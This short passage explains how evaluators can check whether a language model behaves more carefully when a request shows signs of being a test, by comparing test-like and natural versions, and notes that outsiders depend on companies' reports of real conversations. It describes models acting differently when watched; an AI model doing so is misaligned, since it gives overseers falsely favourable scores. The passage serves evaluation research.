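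An evaluator can measure part of the effect by giving the model the same request in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the model is more careful with the first form, its test scores are probably too favourable. If it behaves the same with both, it may have ignored the signs or recognized both forms as tests. A company that runs its own chatbot can also, with its users' permission, have people judge a random sample of real conversations. Outside evaluators rarely have access to these conversations, so they have to rely on the company's report.
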